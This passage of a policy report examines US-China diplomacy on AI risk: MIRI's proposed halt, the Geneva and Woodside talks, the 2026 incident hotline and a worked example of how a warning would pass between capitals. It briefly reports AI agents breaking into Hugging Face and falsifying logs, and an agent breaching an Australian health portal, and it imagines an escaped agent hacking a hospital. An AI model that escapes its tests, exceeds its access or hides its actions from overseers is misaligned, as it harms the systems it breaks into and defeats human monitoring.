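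Countries outside the agreement could host AI companies and researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would leave about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both superpowers might leave a couple of years before someone else did. MIRI would respond by denying chips to countries that stayed out, offering members supervised computing power, and forbidding researchers to help banned projects abroad. This would be easier with fewer independent frontier projects, so a successful multinational model could make MIRI's agreement harder to reach unless the model's owners joined.

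The draft may also be getting out of date. It lets people keep using existing models because it assumes that governments will act before those models can do much of the work of improving AI. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do that work, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be much more intrusive.

If the two superpowers adopted the agreement and could enforce it, it would slow the race more directly than any of the middle-power plans. MIRI does not expect them to accept it all at once. They would first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Later they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits. The early steps require far less trust than a halt, and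 could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings even if the two countries never agreed to stop.

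## The talks between the United States and China

One of the early steps in MIRI's plan is a secure channel between American and Chinese officials, and the two governments have only got about that far. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Reaching that agreement took almost three years, and by early December neither government had explained how the line would work.

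### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

The official talks on AI began with a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where President Biden promised President Xi Jinping a meeting of experts on AI risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals.

The experts met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He had given them some reason to in 2022, when he publicly called for the largest possible American lead in advanced chips.

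Sullivan also thought that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, so the risk of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American research closely and that the heads of China's leading laboratories have complained of too little computing power. An alarming enough model could change Chinese officials' minds if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, they may have understood the danger all along and preferred to use the talks to seek concessions on chips.

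Biden and Xi still reached one agreement that year. When they met in Peru in November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan quotes it in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). This is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some accounts describe it. Under the agreement, AI could identify incoming missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Neither country was likely to want a machine to make that decision, so both gave up little by agreeing, and neither could check that the other was keeping the promise. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

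### How unofficial talks prepared the nuclear statement

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who had taken part in Track Two talks on military AI, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that only years of quiet unofficial dialogue on this subject made the nuclear statement possible. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes one such series, in which the think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing convened security experts in neutral countries over five years. The Berggruen Institute helped pay for it. In *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, the institute's co-founder, Gardels, hoped that dialogue would lead to a code of conduct for military AI, but the two governments have not adopted one.

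People who spend years in unofficial, or Track Two, meetings have an interest in believing that they work. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives a more specific account. China cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran and her colleagues used Track Two meetings to float ideas about who might take part in renewed talks and what they might discuss. They then took the ideas into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi restored the military talks at Woodside. It is easier to try out several ideas in an unofficial meeting because one that fails there embarrasses neither government.

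Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, attended several of these meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She found that people spoke more candidly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. According to Shanahan, the Chinese participants still considered China the underdog, but for the first time they said AI was too important not to discuss. This change fits Sullivan's explanation of Geneva better than Remler's, although academics may say things in private that their government does not believe.

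Unofficial talks also need governments that are willing to use the results. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks such talks can gain time and show each side how the other makes decisions, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants complained that the Trump administration gave them less attention than its predecessors had.

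### The lapse in 2025 and the effect of Mythos

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the official dialogue, but he found its officials uninterested. No further meeting therefore followed the one in Geneva for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called this gap remarkable, given how quickly AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing.

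Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's mind in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model's hacking abilities had alarmed Washington and Beijing, and that the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. The alarm in China was partly about falling behind. Remler said that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". On May 19, China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

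Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York in September to prepare for the next summit. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. It could cover rogue AI operating anywhere in the world and autonomous actions that the other country might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

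*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) described the New York exchanges as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Bessent and He already met regularly about tariffs, so this gave the two governments a working high-level channel for discussing AI. But it also put AI safety in the same negotiations as chips and minerals, where either side could hold up progress on one issue to get its way on another. Gorbachev did something similar at Reykjavik when he tied missile cuts to limits on American missile defence.

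### The September agreement

Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24. That day Trump wrote that AI would be high on the agenda, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi told him that the competition should be a race to catch up with one another, not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser (The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026)).

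The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account is less definite in the passages Lonergan quotes, which say that the two countries "can continue" their dialogue, should jointly prevent misuse of AI, and must keep it under human control. According to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the American points, Trump and Xi also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

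The two governments still described the channel somewhat differently in November. On November 10, Bessent said in New York that they had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the leaders met again nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported only an agreement in principle to explore a notification system, whose scope and operation remained unclear. This weaker description fits what is publicly known better than Bessent's does.

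### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China reported a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

It is doubtful whether the leaders' meeting counts as the exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the phrase to mean the leaders' own meeting, in which case they kept to the schedule. But they also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss, which left little time for the details of an incident line. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of AI officials by early December. The Board of Trade, which was chartered at the May summit, had already met by video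 on November 13, and China's commerce ministry said so publicly. If AI specialists had met too, one government would probably have mentioned it.

The United States and China have not announced who would staff the AI channel, how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, or whether companies must report incidents to their own governments. Proposals on all three questions come from outside experts.

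### From detection to reply

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a security test at an American company and breaks into a hospital's computers in Chengdu. If the channel worked as the experts suggest, the warning would go through six stages.

1. **Detection.** The company notices unusual traffic, or the hospital does. The company may be slow to notice and may have unreliable records. When nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a VOA report on the planned channel.
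2. **Report at home.** The company tells the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need systems requiring large AI companies to do this. A company without such a duty might prefer to fix the problem quietly.
3. **Threshold.** American officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo expects unauthorised access to computers in either country to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital down.
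4. **Warning.** A duty officer tells a counterpart in Beijing what the agent is doing and how to block it, and says that nobody ordered the intrusion. The message has to be specific enough to help without revealing how the model works.
5. **Reply.** Chinese officials confirm that they have received the warning, check it against the hospital's records and report any damage. If the agent had reached nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear of it quickly, according to Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings.
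6. **Review.** Specialists from both countries later compare their records and work out how to prevent a repetition.

Under Chan's threshold, the Americans might say nothing while the agent explored the hospital's network and call only once the computers had failed. Under Triolo's, they would call earlier, but the two offices might have to deal with many minor break-ins.

Whether Beijing believed the warning would depend partly on its timing. Suppose Chinese investigators have found the intrusion and think there is a 40 percent chance that it was an accident and a 60 percent chance that it was an attack. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80 percent of accidents and a false one after 20 percent of attacks, to cover them up. By Bayes' rule, a warning should raise the investigators' estimate of an accident to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 percent. A warning that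 arrives before anyone in China has noticed the intrusion is more convincing, because attackers seldom alert their own targets. If Washington would send such a warning after only 5 percent of attacks, and the other figures stay the same, the estimate rises to about 91 percent.

A working channel would also make silence suspicious. With the first set of numbers, if no warning came, the estimated chance of an accident would fall from 40 percent to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48), or about 14 percent. A company that hid an escape from its own government could therefore make an accident look like an attack, so each government should settle its companies' duty to report escapes before the two rely on the channel.

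The channel would help less with deliberate attacks using AI, Sisson's other category of incident. Either government might warn the other about criminals or terrorists, but neither would report its own attacks.

### What made Cold War hotlines useful

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that diplomatic messages were too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how the Soviet ambassador in Washington had sent messages by telegraph runner and could only hope that the runner would not stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline in several crises, including the Six Day War of 1967. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give warning of some planned missile launches, so officials knew which kinds of events called for a message.

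The United States and China already have emergency lines, one set up in 1998 between the two capitals and another in 2008 between their armed forces. In 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, America's top general, Mark Milley, reportedly reassured his counterpart over the military line. But when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023, Chinese officials ignored American calls. Most hotline messages are secret, so how well the lines work is hard to measure. Still, the balloon episode suggests that a new AI line could also fail because one side does not answer.

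Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings around the channel to address this. It models them on a series of talks in which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. American and Chinese officials would agree on definitions of AI incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents afterwards. Officials who had already worked together might be more likely to answer in a crisis. But China's suspension of military talks in 2022 shows that regular meetings can also stop when tension is highest.

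Ruhl would add an arrangement closer to the 1971 agreement, in which each country would tell the other before it began a major training run or deployed a new military system that used AI. These warnings would reveal more than accident reports because they would disclose the sender's plans, so they would be better evidence of good intentions and harder to get.

### The 2023 list of measures

The 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley produced six kinds of confidence-building measure for AI. The table compares them with what the United States and China had announced by early December 2026.

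| Measure | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| **Crisis hotlines** | Agreed in September, but not explained |
| **Sharing incident reports** | Under discussion, with no threshold |
| **Published descriptions of models** | Nothing announced |
| **Marks on AI-generated content** | Nothing announced |
| **Joint attacks on models and crisis exercises** | Nothing announced |
| **Sharing datasets and tests** | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practice |

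Some of the missing measures would make the first two work better. A crisis exercise would test whether a warning reaches the right person, and a description of the escaped model would help Chinese officials judge what it could do. Lonergan thinks the whole arrangement is best called "confidence-building measures", since it has no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development.

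### The unwritten understanding on military AI

On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But according to a later VOA report, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

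"Involved" could also mean very little. The Turkish column *Yapay zekâya kırmızı telefon*, in Hürriyet, retells a CNN report about the 2026 war with Iran. An American analyst used AI to help write an intelligence report, which said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to stop the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when a review found that the AI had misidentified the cargo. People were involved at every stage, including the review, so the understanding Bessent described would have allowed everything that happened before it.

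Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their enemies can. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless there is a clear list of decisions reserved for people. The American armed forces are under the same pressure, as their use of Maven against Iran showed.

### Chips, copying and Trump's rejection of global rules

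The leaders met at the Shenzhen summit and promised more cooperation on AI, despite a dispute over the new American chip rule that had come out three days earlier. But export controls had already diverted the Geneva talks, and the new rule gave Chinese negotiators another reason to bring them up.

In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one to reproduce its abilities cheaply. The office said distillation removes safety protections, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. Shortly before the September summit, the administration repeated the charge against Chinese companies and threatened sanctions. The dispute makes it awkward for the two countries to share how they test models, because a detailed account of how to test a model may also help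 someone copy it. Triolo expects that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, though he conceded that people had to watch it carefully. Xi called for cooperation on safety at the summit (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Trump's position does not rule out a line of communication between the two capitals, since that is not global regulation, but it does make a binding limit on AI development very unlikely while he is president.

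Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would accept such a limit either, because China is behind, and rules that slow everyone down most disadvantage the country in the lead. When American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced models, the idea was poorly received in China, where critics suspected an attempt to hold back Chinese developers.

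### What part the allies had

Allied governments played a larger part at the beginning than they have since. Two weeks before the Woodside summit, Britain hosted both countries at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where they signed a joint declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 agreements are only between Washington and Beijing. The American summary of the September summit gives allies no role in the SI Dialogue, and no allied government appears to have said that Washington consulted it. In 1979, by contrast, NATO set up a committee of allies to follow the American missile talks with Moscow.

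Allies have good reasons to want something similar. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, so AI accidents already cross borders between allies. One of Ruhl's scenarios for a hotline call is a dangerous AI in a third country's laboratory, and that country might well be Britain or France. Under the present plan, the United States and China could discuss such an emergency without including the government best placed to stop it.

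Allied unity probably did not lead China to negotiate. The talks revived between May and September 2026, when Washington was cutting its allies off from Mythos 5 and delaying British access to new models. The immediate cause was a model built by one American company. The allies did act together on controls on exports of chip-making machines, but this added to the complaint that Chinese officials had raised in Geneva. Those controls may also have given Beijing a reason to talk, since it wants the United States to relax its restrictions on chips.

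If Bessent's exchange of testing practices goes ahead, American officials can draw on methods they developed with Britain, Singapore and others.

### American, Chinese and sceptical views

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content for now with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that would start with information sharing that demands little of either country, before moving to closer cooperation. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*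 (2026) asked for more, including a discussion of how fast the most advanced AI should develop, but the published results of the September summit do not mention such a discussion.

Other Americans worry that the talks will go too far. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports discussion and crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit, because rivals could use such a limit to catch up. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning of where talks can lead. But the Soviet Union was able to cheat on that treaty partly because nobody could enforce it, so the example is a better argument against limits without inspection than against enforceable ones.

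Chinese opinion is also divided. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. Commentators in Chinese state media have been more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported their argument that Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expect American controls to tighten regardless of what the two governments discuss, and the chip rule of November 16 has probably strengthened that belief.

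Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would judge the summits by whether they produce working arrangements that do not need a president to step in at every dispute. By that standard, the Board of Trade has made a start, but the AI channel has not. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could make progress on the AI channel there by naming an office in each capital to answer the line and agreeing on a date to test it, neither of which would require much trust.
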